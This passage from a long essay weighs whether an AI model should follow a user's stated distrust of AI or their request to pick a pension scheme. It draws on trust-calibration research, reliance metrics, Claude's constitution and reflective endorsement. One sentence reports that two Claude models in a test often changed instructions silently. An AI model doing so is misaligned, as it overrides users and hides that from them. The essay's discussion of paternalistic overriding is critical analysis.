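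Complexity, inexperience and the tendency to favor the present are all reasons not to treat the pension request as a settled preference. Hardly any of the five conditions applies to sorting email. Reliance is good evidence of what people want in repeated, low-stakes tasks with quick feedback, but much weaker evidence in decisions where a mistake would harm them most.

### The charge of paternalism

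Supporters of revealed preference can reasonably reply that people are often tired, inexperienced or in a hurry, so an assistant that may set aside their choices on those grounds can set aside nearly any choice. This would be paternalism, because the assistant would be overriding adults for their own good, and the company that trained it would be deciding what that good is. Philosophers who want to filter out people's mistaken preferences face the same problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, paternalism is hard to avoid once someone else decides which of a person's preferences count.

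Critics of government "nudges", which steer people towards better choices, have made two further points that apply to assistants. *Be Happy*, a review of policies based on behavioural research, reports the concern that nudges deprive people of chances to notice and correct their own biases. A dieter might learn to avoid the sweets aisle, for example, but wouldn't learn this if the shop had been rearranged for them. Critics also argue that if biases are as common as behavioural economists believe, nobody can easily identify people's "true" preferences. An assistant that corrected for the pension user's haste would have to guess what they would choose without it.

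This reply is convincing against an assistant that refuses the request or quietly does something else. It is much weaker against one that asks a question or shows which fee decided the matter, because the user can still go ahead. It can also count against the second answer, since an assistant that dismisses "I don't trust AI" as noise is also judging what the user really prefers without consulting them.

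Beshears and colleagues would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation", but they don't think those are the only options. A doctor advises patients and even makes some decisions for them, using authority that the patients have delegated and can take back. Beshears and colleagues would let governments offer similar advice, which people would be free to ignore, when the various signs of what people want agree, but they think government should withdraw when those signs conflict.

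The pension user's signs do conflict, but an assistant can't withdraw as a government can. A government that stays out leaves people to choose for themselves, whereas this user has tried to hand the choice over, and the form is due tonight. If the assistant stepped back, it would override the one clear decision the user has made. The doctor is the better model. The assistant can pick a scheme, as the user asked, and give a reason that the user can reject before signing.

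## The third answer: aim at reliance that matches how reliable the AI is

People who give the third answer ask whether this user should follow this AI on this decision, rather than trying to satisfy either the remark about distrust or the request. For the pension user, that depends on how likely the assistant is to compare the two schemes correctly, how likely the user is to manage it alone tonight, and how much a mistake would cost. The user should follow the assistant on fees if it is good with them and the user isn't, whatever the user thinks of AI, but shouldn't follow it on exit charges if it often gets those wrong, even if the user wants to.

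The user's words and behaviour still count as evidence. The user may distrust the assistant because they caught it in an error, and the request suggests that they aren't confident in their own reading of the documents. But the user can be wrong on both points, and supporters of this answer would check both against the assistant's record.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Engineers and psychologists developed this view by studying aircraft, ships and factories. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) introduced the field's terms for two opposite failures. Misuse means relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse means not using automation that would have helped.

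Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both too much and too little reliance. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Advice to trust automation more would have suited the mill operators but made things worse on the ship.

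Lee and See argue that because people can seldom understand a complicated system completely, trust guides how much they rely on it. Trust guides them well only if it fits the system. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) traces the idea of calibrated trust to work by Muir in 1987. Trust is calibrated when it corresponds exactly to what a system can do and how well it performs, and users then neither misuse nor disuse the system. By this standard, "I don't trust AI" can be treated as a prediction of how well the AI will perform. It may underestimate the AI on fee tables and be about right on exit charges.

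But calibrated trust is still an attitude, and a customer can sensibly follow a bank adviser they don't trust, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). People's reports of their reliance also match their behavior only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

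Researchers have therefore turned to measuring behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such experiments and found no agreed measure. Ten checked whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed, and two looked at whether the AI's influence on people did good or harm. In 20 of the 22, people answered a question, saw the AI's advice, and then answered again. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone followed the advice or already agreed with it.

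### Two users who switch equally often

The simplest measure is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer. Suppose two users each answer many two-option questions, such as which of two pension funds will cost less over ten years. Each user disagrees with the AI on 100 questions, of which the AI gets 70 right and the user gets 30 right.

Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user switches to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the user rejects.

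| | User A | User B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switches when the AI is right (out of 70) | 49 | 40 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (out of 30) | 12 | 21 |
| Switch rate | 61% | 61% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 70% |
| Under-reliance | 30% | 43% |
| Right in the end (out of 100) | 67 | 49 |

A company that logged only how often people accepted its assistant's advice would see no difference between these users. But B is more likely to switch when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Someone who switched on 61 questions picked at random would end up right on about 54, so B is worse than chance at choosing when to switch. This is why Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, says that we can't infer from use or delegation alone whether people's reliance is well calibrated. We also need to know how good the system is.

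Schemmer and colleagues turn the two kinds of error round and measure success:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the user corrected by following the AI ÷ all wrong first answers for which the AI gave the right one.
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the user kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers for which the AI gave wrong advice.

User A scores 49 ÷ 70 = 70% on the first and 18 ÷ 30 = 60% on the second. User B scores 57% and 30%. With two options, these scores are 100% minus under-reliance and 100% minus over-reliance. A perfect user would score 100% on both, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt anyone will, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could spot.

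Definitions vary, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. The formulas that Raees and Papangelis list divide cases of over-reliance by all 100 disagreements, which gives 12% for A and 21% for B. By that definition, a user's over-reliance falls when the AI makes fewer mistakes, even if the user is as gullible as before.

Interpreting Schemmer and colleagues' experiment requires both of their measures. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate in general. They picked the reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw the advice without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. They mostly stuck to their first answers and hardly distinguished good advice from bad, because they switched from a wrong answer to right advice 30% of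 the time and from a right answer to wrong advice 28% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people erred in the other direction and overrode wrong advice only 38% to 40% of the time.

### Relying too much or on the wrong things

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that these measures depend on hindsight. Suppose the AI's 30 wrong answers look exactly like its 70 right ones. The user then does best by accepting all 100, which gets 70 right, but their over-reliance would be 100%. Guo and colleagues find the same contradiction in published research. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI would alone, they seem to have relied on it too little, yet researchers often blame the loss on people accepting its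 mistakes and call it over-reliance.

Their alternative starts from the reliance level, the probability that the user ends up with the AI's answer given that the two first disagreed:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ user's own answer)

Guo and colleagues also use the switch rate, but they compare it with the level that a perfectly rational person would reach with the same information. Someone above that level over-relies on the AI, and someone below it under-relies. They then split a user's lost score into reliance loss, which comes from relying too much or too little, and discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions.

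Suppose that each right answer in the example is worth one point, and that a perfectly rational user could tell from the details of each question who was right. That user would switch 70 times and score 100. If limited to 61 switches, the same user would switch only where the AI was right and score 91. Users A and B therefore each lose 9 points by relying on the AI slightly too little. A loses another 24 points by switching on the wrong questions, and B loses another 42.

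Guo and colleagues divide these losses by the most that good judgement could add to a simple policy of always following the AI or never following it. Always following it scores 70, so the divisor is 30. Reliance loss is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.3 for both users, while discrimination loss is 0.8 for A and 1.4 for B. A total above 1 means that the user would have done better with the simple policy, which is true even of A, who seemed fairly discerning. Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious version, because it is generous to assume that a rational user could always tell who was right.

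A user with a large reliance loss needs to trust the assistant more, or less, overall, while one with a large discrimination loss needs to know which lines to check. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely. Participants did follow the AI a little too often, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Far more came from following it on the wrong questions. If pension decisions are similar, this is a further reason to mark the doubtful lines instead of adding a general warning.

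### Reliability changes with the task and the model

To aim at the right level of reliance, designers need to know how reliable the assistant is, and no single number measures that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, they succeeded on 86% of the groups on average.

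The second figure matters more to someone who delegates, because a form with sixteen boxes is wrong if any box is wrong, while a person who asks one question can accept a small chance of error. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so their results overstate how often models make mistakes on ordinary easy tasks and are better evidence of how much reliability varies.

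Reliability varies a good deal even within one model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met the stricter standard on 83% of the groups about mathematics and following procedures, but on 62% of those that tested vision. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on groups with text alone, and between 64% and 89% on groups with images. The pension user may therefore get a more reliable comparison by pasting in the terms than by photographing them. Reliability also depends on a model's settings. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 81% to 63% when the researchers reduced the amount of reasoning it did before answering. Scores can also change between versions. Fable 5.2 scored 74% overall, up from 50% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, so a user who learned to distrust the older version on these tasks would be too wary of the newer one.

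People can't easily guess where a model will fail. Kelly and colleagues found that the kinds of question people found hardest tended to be easiest for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did poorly at counting objects. A model can also answer one version of a question correctly and fail on another. When one of the better models made a mistake in a group of four variants, it usually answered three of them correctly on every try and made mistakes only on the other one.

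Defenders of the third answer can reply that matching reliance to reliability is still worthwhile even though reliability changes. A user's distrust may date from a model they tried two years ago, and so may their habit of accepting whatever the assistant writes. The company can test each new model on each kind of task and adjust what the assistant tells people. The third answer has an advantage over simply obeying the user's words because it also treats mistaken distrust as a problem.

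The reply is reasonable, but it leaves the assistant's maker to judge how much people should rely on its product. A company that overrates its model would encourage over-reliance while believing it was correcting unjustified distrust. Outside testers could reduce that risk.

The assistant also can't identify which of its answers are wrong, or it would correct them. It can at most estimate the probability that an answer is wrong, and its expressions of doubt may not reflect that probability well. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues didn't count how often the models hedged in correct answers, so users can't tell from these figures whether to heed the doubt.

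*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that matching reliance to reliability will matter more as models improve, because a more capable system's mistakes look more convincing and are harder for people to catch. That is a good reason not to count on the user's checks, but a weaker reason to expect more harm overall, since better models also make fewer mistakes.

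### Decisions with no correct answer

Every formula so far requires knowing the correct answer. A hotel review is either genuine or fake, but the right pension choice depends partly on whether the user prefers a guaranteed income or money to leave to their children. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly developed these measures on tasks where people accept or reject a single answer that is clearly right or wrong, and that there are still few measures for generative AI.

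Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied decisions of the other kind. They gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency, and used a questionnaire about each person's values to decide what three AI advisers would say about each dilemma. When participants chose which adviser to ask, their most common choice, made 40% of the time, was one that argued from their values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. Perhaps they wanted a challenge from someone who understood them. Nobody could score that choice as over-reliance or under-reliance.

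It can be unclear whether a person has relied on a chatbot at all. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user who accepts an assistant's argument but rejects its recommendation. Another user may reject every suggestion in a long conversation but still adopt the assistant's framing of the problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by what happens to the user instead of by whether the AI's answer was correct. On their definition, a person over-relies if they rely on the AI and don't get the outcome they wanted. A person under-relies if they don't rely on the AI and miss the outcome they wanted, when relying on the AI was the only way to get it. Researchers might have to wait days or weeks to learn whether the person got that outcome.

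This works well for something like a job application, but poorly for a pension. The outcome may take twenty years, and a sensible choice can turn out badly because markets fall. The user will never see how they would have fared in the other scheme. Outcomes averaged over thousands of users could still show whether an assistant gives good pension advice, but not whether this user should follow that advice tonight.

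Defenders have a better reply for the single case, which is to separate the questions that have correct answers from those that depend on the user's priorities. Most consequential decisions contain both. The pension user can rely on the assistant for what each scheme charges, whether a guarantee survives the transfer and when the form is due, as far as its accuracy on each justifies. How to weigh a guaranteed income against an inheritance is up to the user. But the user has asked the assistant to choose, so it needs to learn their priorities, and one question about what they want the money for would probably be enough.

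### People who want to decide for themselves

Even when there is a correct answer, some people would rather make their own decision than have the most accurate one. The formulas still count it as an error when they reject good advice. Irlenbusch warns against treating all resistance to AI as irrational, since it can express a principled concern for agency or dignity.

Park and colleagues found some evidence of this. They asked participants to imagine new tasks and choose which of the three advisers to use, if any. Participants turned all three down 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. The advisers were the same, so participants were responding to the role. Some may just have thought that a mistake would do more harm if the adviser acted alone, and the tasks were only imagined. Still, a more accurate adviser might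 not have persuaded everyone who refused.

Supporters of the third answer can include this in their calculation, because in decision theory a person can value anything, not only accuracy. Suppose picking the better scheme is worth £1,000 to the pension user and making the choice personally is worth £100. They should then hand the choice over only if the assistant's chance of picking correctly is more than 10 percentage points higher than their own. If they would instead pay £100 to avoid the decision, they should hand it over even if the assistant is slightly worse at it.

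The calculation is sound, but an assistant can't do it with test results alone. It also needs to know how much the user cares about making the choice themselves, which means going back to what the user says and does. If "I don't trust AI" means that the user expects mistakes, the assistant can answer with its record on fee comparisons. But even a better record wouldn't answer a user who means that a machine shouldn't be choosing someone's pension.

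## The fourth answer: aim at what the user would endorse on reflection

Supporters of the fourth answer start from the point that even a very accurate assistant needs to know how much the pension user cares about making the choice themselves. They treat "I don't trust AI" and the request to choose a scheme as two pieces of evidence about what the user would approve of after thinking it over with the relevant facts and no deadline. This approval is called reflective endorsement.

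### The passage on reliance in Claude's constitution

Anthropic has adopted a version of this answer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, counts reliance as acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should just supply the code. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources.

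The programmer and the lonely person might both open the app every evening, so counting visits wouldn't distinguish them. They differ in what they would think of the habit if they reflected on it.

Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The passage on reliance can therefore influence later models, although Anthropic warns that their behaviour won't always match the constitution. *Claude's Constitution*, the web copy that Anthropic has promised to keep up to date, still refers readers to the announcement.

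Askell and colleagues also list five things for Claude to weigh in any request. For the pension user, the immediate desire is a completed form, and the final goal is presumably a secure retirement. The remark about distrust may express a background standard, such as not wanting a machine to have the last word. The other two are the user's long-term wellbeing and their right to make decisions about their own life. Claude has to balance all five without a fixed ranking.

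Under the same passage, Claude should also not encourage reliance that isn't in the person's "genuine interest", and this test could conflict with what the person would endorse on reflection. If a user would, on reflection, rather choose alone and do slightly worse financially, the reflection test favours leaving the choice to them, but their financial interest favours the assistant's pick. Counting control over one's own life as part of one's interest reduces the conflict, but Claude still has to judge how much weight to give it.

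### Higher-order desires and ideal advisers

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt provided much of the vocabulary for this answer in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which points out that people have desires about their own desires. One addict wishes their craving for a drug would go away, while another is content to have it. Both take the drug, but only the first acts on a desire they would rather not act on. Likewise, the pension user might hand over the choice gladly, or while wishing they were someone who read the documents. In the second case, "I don't trust AI" may be a complaint about their own behaviour.

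Another philosopher, Gary Watson, asked why a desire should have more authority just because it is about another desire. The user's wish to be more self-reliant could be left over from a parent's nagging. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton argued that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want them to want in their actual situation. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

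The ideal adviser has to consider what would help the real person. A fully informed version of the pension user would understand both schemes and need no help, so an assistant that did only what that version would want for themselves would give the real user no help with the form. An adviser who knew that the real user was tired and had two hours left might tell them to leave the fee comparison to the assistant and spend the time deciding between a guaranteed income and an inheritance.

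Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply related ideas to AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. This gives an assistant cause to look for the reasons behind the remark and the request, especially when the user has never faced such a decision and may have no settled preference about it. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant rather than satisfy an idealised set of preferences. They want the people with a stake in the assistant to negotiate and agree on those standards.

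### Reading words and actions by one rule

An assistant needs a way to combine a remark and a request if it is to use both as evidence of the same thing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed one for robots in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat whatever a person says or does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people tend to choose options leading to results they value. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that it was about to do something bad. An instruction is also a choice, because the person could have said something else. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have told it to.

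The probability that a person chooses option c from a set C is

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × r) over every option in C

Here r(c) is how much the person values what the option leads to, and β is how consistently they pick better options. If β is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very high, they almost always choose the best option. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's values from the choice. It combines several pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct only if the pieces are independent given the person's values.

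Suppose the user in the pension case either wants to keep control of the choice (K) or is content to delegate it (D), and the assistant starts by treating the two as equally likely. The probabilities here are illustrative. The probability that a user says they distrust AI is 0.8 if they want control and 0.4 if they are content to delegate. The probability that they delegate is 0.3 if they want control and 0.9 if they are content to delegate. If the deadline leaves no alternative, the probability that a user who wants control delegates rises to 0.8.

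| What the assistant knows | Keep control (K) | Content to delegate (D) | Probability of K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The remark | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 67% |
| The remark and the request, with other options open | 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 40% |
| The remark and the request, with no alternative | 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 64% |

The user's words and actions are identical in the last two rows, but they now support the opposite conclusion. When users have other options, those who are content to delegate are three times as likely to do so as those who want control, so the request outweighs the remark. When there is no alternative, nearly everyone delegates, so the request is very weak evidence of what the user wants, and the remark outweighs it.

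The formula shows why the deadline matters. Suppose a user wants control, and exp(β × r) is 3 for delegating and totals 7 for the other options, such as phoning an adviser in the morning. The chance of delegating is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. If the deadline reduces that total from 7 to 0.75, the chance rises to 3 ÷ 3.75, or 0.8, even though the user likes delegating no more than before. An economist would need to know the alternatives to interpret the choice, but an assistant can easily overlook them because they never appear in the chat.

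The assistant may not know how much the deadline limits the user's options. The pension user could still ask for a plain comparison and choose alone tonight. If the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to have other options or none, the probability of K is 55%.

The starting probability also matters. Few people care about controlling how their email is sorted, so an assistant might start at 10% for K. The same remark and request, with other options open, would then lower that to 7%.

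The multiplication is also open to doubt, because the user put the remark and the request in one message. Some people who are happy to delegate may say they distrust AI because they feel sheepish about their request. If this raised the chance of the remark from 0.4 to 0.6 among people who are happy to delegate and do so, the 40% in the table would fall to 31%.

Jeon and colleagues point out that people choose what kind of evidence to give. The pension user could have typed "don't decide this for me" but made a general remark about AI instead. That choice counts somewhat in favour of D, unless they didn't realise they could give such an instruction.

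### When a question is worth its cost

At 55% or 64%, the assistant is close to guessing, and it can ask the user instead. Askell and colleagues want Claude to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The 2025 version of the Model Spec tells OpenAI's models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends. OpenAI gives the example of a model that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files.

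A question takes up the user's time, though, so it is worth asking mainly when the evidence is nearly even and a wrong guess would do serious harm that is hard to reverse. With the pension user, the assistant could guess wrong by choosing for someone who wanted control, or by handing the choice back to someone who then picks badly or misses the deadline. Suppose, for illustration, that either mistake does 20 units of harm, and that asking a question does 2 units by using up the user's time and patience.

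| Response | Cost if the user wants control | Cost if content to delegate | Expected cost when K is 64% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a scheme and send the form | 20 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Hand the choice back | 0 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Recommend a scheme and leave the form unsent | 6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Ask, and get a clear answer | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Asking has the lowest expected loss here, but it wouldn't if any of the three conditions failed. If a wrong guess meant a loss of 1 unit, as it might with a recipe, asking would be worse than guessing wrong. If the user could cancel the transfer next week, a wrong guess might mean a loss of 3 units, and handing the choice back would have an expected loss of about 1. Its expected loss would also be 1 if the assistant were 95% sure that the user wanted control.

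A compromise is often available, and asking the user is worthwhile only if it is better than the compromise too. Recommending a scheme and leaving the form unsent is fairly good for both kinds of user. It still has a drawback for a user who wants control, because they may sign the form with whatever scheme is already named on it. But if the user's answer would be wrong one time in five and the assistant followed it, the expected loss from asking would be 2 + 4 = 6, which is more than the loss from the compromise.

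The wording of the question therefore matters. Ellis and Huang's subjects were poor at choosing an agent to act for them, so asking the user to choose between two concrete ways of finishing the job is safer than asking "How much should I decide for you?" In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, a robot learned most at first from demonstrations and later from asking people to compare two options. They suggest choosing whichever kind of question should yield the most information, after allowing for the effort it takes. But an assistant needs only information that could change what it does, and asking why the user distrusts AI might produce a revealing answer that changes nothing on the form.

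For the pension user, the assistant could ask:

> You said you don't trust AI. Would you like me to pick a scheme and explain why, or show you the differences that matter most and let you choose? Either way, I'll fill in the form and you can check it before it's submitted.

This repeats the remark, so the user can correct the assistant if it took a grumble too seriously. The user can answer in a few words, and both options produce a finished form tonight. The assistant can compare the schemes before it asks, since it needs the comparison either way. But it should hold back its recommendation until the user answers, because seeing the name of the "better" scheme would make it harder to choose independently. If the user replies "whatever's easiest", the assistant can recommend a scheme and leave the form unsent.

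### Reflection may not give one result

The fourth answer assumes that there is something the user would endorse on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people can always place their values on one scale. The pension user might think for a month and still be unable to rank a guaranteed income above or below money for their children.

Even when people do rank their options, the ranking can depend on how they reached it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are the same. People's preferences also vary with whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A user might settle on the guarantee after thinking first about being poor at ninety, but on the other scheme after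 thinking first about their children.

Defenders can reply that an assistant rarely needs reflection to produce a single result. However the user reflected, they would be unlikely to approve of a form the assistant sent without showing them, or a choice based on the wrong exit charge. If reflection could support either scheme, the assistant has good reason to let the user decide.

This works for ruling out bad methods, but it can't settle everything. Kanwal and Tran discuss a stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues, under which an AI system may act only in ways that are at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences in question. Inaction always passes this test, so an assistant that followed the rule would probably often do nothing. It would fail most of the people who asked it for help, including the pension user, who would miss the deadline.

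It is also unclear when the user is supposed to reflect. Kanwal and Tran define reflective endorsement by the preferences a person has at the end of a period. They measure how dissatisfied the person would then be with everything that had happened, and require that dissatisfaction to stay below a limit. This accounts for regret, but a person's later preferences may not come from careful thought. Someone may be pleased with a bad pension choice because they never learned about the fees. The better standard for the assistant is what the user would think given the facts available tonight and enough time to consider them.

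### Whose opinion is it?

Nobody can observe what a user would endorse on reflection, so an assistant could easily mistake its own opinion for theirs. An assistant that favours low fees might conclude that any sensible person would favour them on reflection, and give little weight to what the user said about guarantees. This mistake is more likely under the fourth answer than under the first two, which have the assistant follow the user's words or behaviour rather than rely only on its own judgement.

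Askell and colleagues warn Claude against assuming too much about what someone "really" wants, and they describe paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may object but should then try to fix it the user's way. OpenAI limits its models' discretion more directly. It wants them to follow its ranking of instructions even when some people would disagree with the result, and it doesn't want them to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's new section on context also covers how models should use conversations and memories to understand people's intentions.

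Written warnings may not be enough. The two Claude models in AlShikh's test often changed instructions silently, though the test can't show whether they did so because of guesses about what people would endorse.

A more practical safeguard is to limit how the assistant uses its guess about what the user would endorse. It can use the guess to decide which facts to show, whether to ask a question and where to stop, but it shouldn't use it to override an explicit instruction. It should also state its assumption in a sentence. A user who reads "I've assumed you care more about a steady income than about leaving money behind" can correct the assumption in seconds. Stating the assumption does less for someone who skims, which is one more reason to ask before filling in the name of a scheme.

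If an assistant's estimate of what users would endorse always matches its own recommendation, even for users with very different priorities, the assistant is probably projecting its own views onto them rather than estimating theirs.

### Conversation changes what people want

The assistant can also make its guess come true by changing what the user prefers. Kanwal and Tran argue that people's preferences have several layers, from passing urges to lasting values, and that they change over time and form partly through interaction. In their model, the state of the world and the person's preferences and beliefs at each step depend on what the AI did at the previous step and on how its designers set up the interaction. They separate these two influences because the AI learns how to act, while designers and institutions are responsible for the setup. So even an assistant that gives good advice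 can influence a user through its interface, for example if accepting a suggestion takes one tap and comparing alternatives takes five.

People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. The pension user is probably in that position. If they let the assistant pick a scheme tonight, they may sincerely approve of it next week partly because it is now theirs. Their approval would be poor evidence that they would have endorsed the choice beforehand, and an assistant that aimed only at later approval could succeed by persuading people to approve of its choices.

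Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers should limit it instead of trying to eliminate it. That is reasonable, since even a neutral list of fees draws attention to fees. But their model is a sketch. It includes a term for the person's dissatisfaction at the end and a limit on how much is acceptable, but they don't explain how to measure the dissatisfaction or set the limit.

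Another possible reply is that conversation can help people work out what they value. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested this with 30 people at the University of Waterloo. In one study, 21 participants judged whether a computer character picking apples among its neighbours' orchards was behaving respectfully. In the other, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk in an unavoidable accident. After each participant commented on some examples, a language model guessed which features they were using, suggested others they might consider, and asked them to explain why each did or didn't matter. Another model, which used the whole conversation, predicted the participant's judgements 9–12% more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue.

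The result suggests that a short reflective conversation can reveal something that examples and comments miss. However, participants judged the 50 test scenarios after the dialogue, so the dialogue may have shaped the judgements it then helped to predict. Someone who hears that they seem to care about property may start to care about it. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning people different suggestions and checking whether their later judgements moved towards the suggestion they heard. The safest way to help the pension user reflect is to give a reason for each scheme without suggesting which reason the user seems to care about more.

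### Behaviour can't identify values on its own

The last difficulty is that behaviour alone may not reveal a person's goals, as Gabriel noted. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that this problem is serious, because the same choices fit both someone who pursues their goals sensibly and someone who has the opposite goals and acts against them. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, reversing the signs of both β and r leaves every probability unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that preferring simpler theories of human decision-making doesn't solve the problem, since it can't rule out the theory that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

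The same problem arises when both theories are plausible, unlike the theory that the pension user is trying to retire poor. The user may delegate because they are content to, or because they want control but give too much weight to the effort of reading tonight. The illustrative 0.3 and 0.9 already depend on an assumption about how often each kind of user delegates. More records of people delegating wouldn't test that assumption, because the records don't show which kind of user each person was.

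What people say can help explain what they do. A user who writes "I'm only asking because it's late" has given a reason that no record of clicks could show. Defenders can add that people constantly face this problem with one another and manage well enough by assuming that others are mostly sensible and sincere. Both replies are good, but both require the assistant to assume that the user is sincere and understands their own motives. Jeon and colleagues warn that if a robot's model of people is wrong, adapting to them could do more harm than good.

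Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as a mistake and what counts as a preference, which brings back the charge of paternalism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal partly answers this charge, because people can agree on how a good assistant should behave without agreeing on a theory of each user's mind. We expect a solicitor to explain the terms, ask about anything that could change their advice, and give the client a chance to read the document before signing it, without having to know what the client would want after perfect reflection.

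## Is the gap a contradiction? Lessons from the privacy paradox

All four answers start from a user whose remark and request seem to conflict. If they don't, the assistant can do what the user asked in a way that respects the distrust. Researchers on online privacy have argued about a similar gap for about 25 years. People say they value privacy and then give away personal data for little in return, a finding these researchers call the privacy paradox.

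### What people said and what they gave away

Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt (2001), in *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*, describe an experiment at Humboldt University in Berlin in which people shopped online for a compact camera or a winter jacket. The participants, almost all students, first answered questions about privacy and signed a statement on the use of their data. More than half signed a version under which the data would go to an anonymous organisation for unknown purposes. An animated sales bot, Luci, then offered them 56 questions, any of which they could decline with a click, and used the answers to rank the products. Some questions were about the camera's zoom or the jacket's size. Others, such as how photogenic or conceited the shoppers thought they were, had little to do with shopping.

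The 171 shoppers in the analysis answered about 86% of the questions. The researchers classed 30% of them as "privacy fundamentalists" because these shoppers had said they were reluctant to reveal almost anything, but this group also answered about 86%. The wording of the privacy statement made no significant difference to how much people told Luci.

But another result from the same experiment fits the paradox poorly. Before the questions began, Luci invited shoppers to enter their home address without giving a reason. Across both versions of the statement, 26% of the fundamentalists did so, compared with 64% of the least concerned shoppers. Stated concern predicted fairly well who would give an address for nothing in return, even though it was a poor predictor of who would answer Luci's questions. Perhaps the fundamentalists accepted the questions because answering them helped them choose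 a camera.

Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne tested the paradox more directly in a 2007 article. They asked students which personal details they would be willing to give a company, and some weeks later had a market researcher ask the same students for those details. The students gave away considerably more than they had said they would. This is harder to explain than the Berlin result, because the question and the later request covered the same details.

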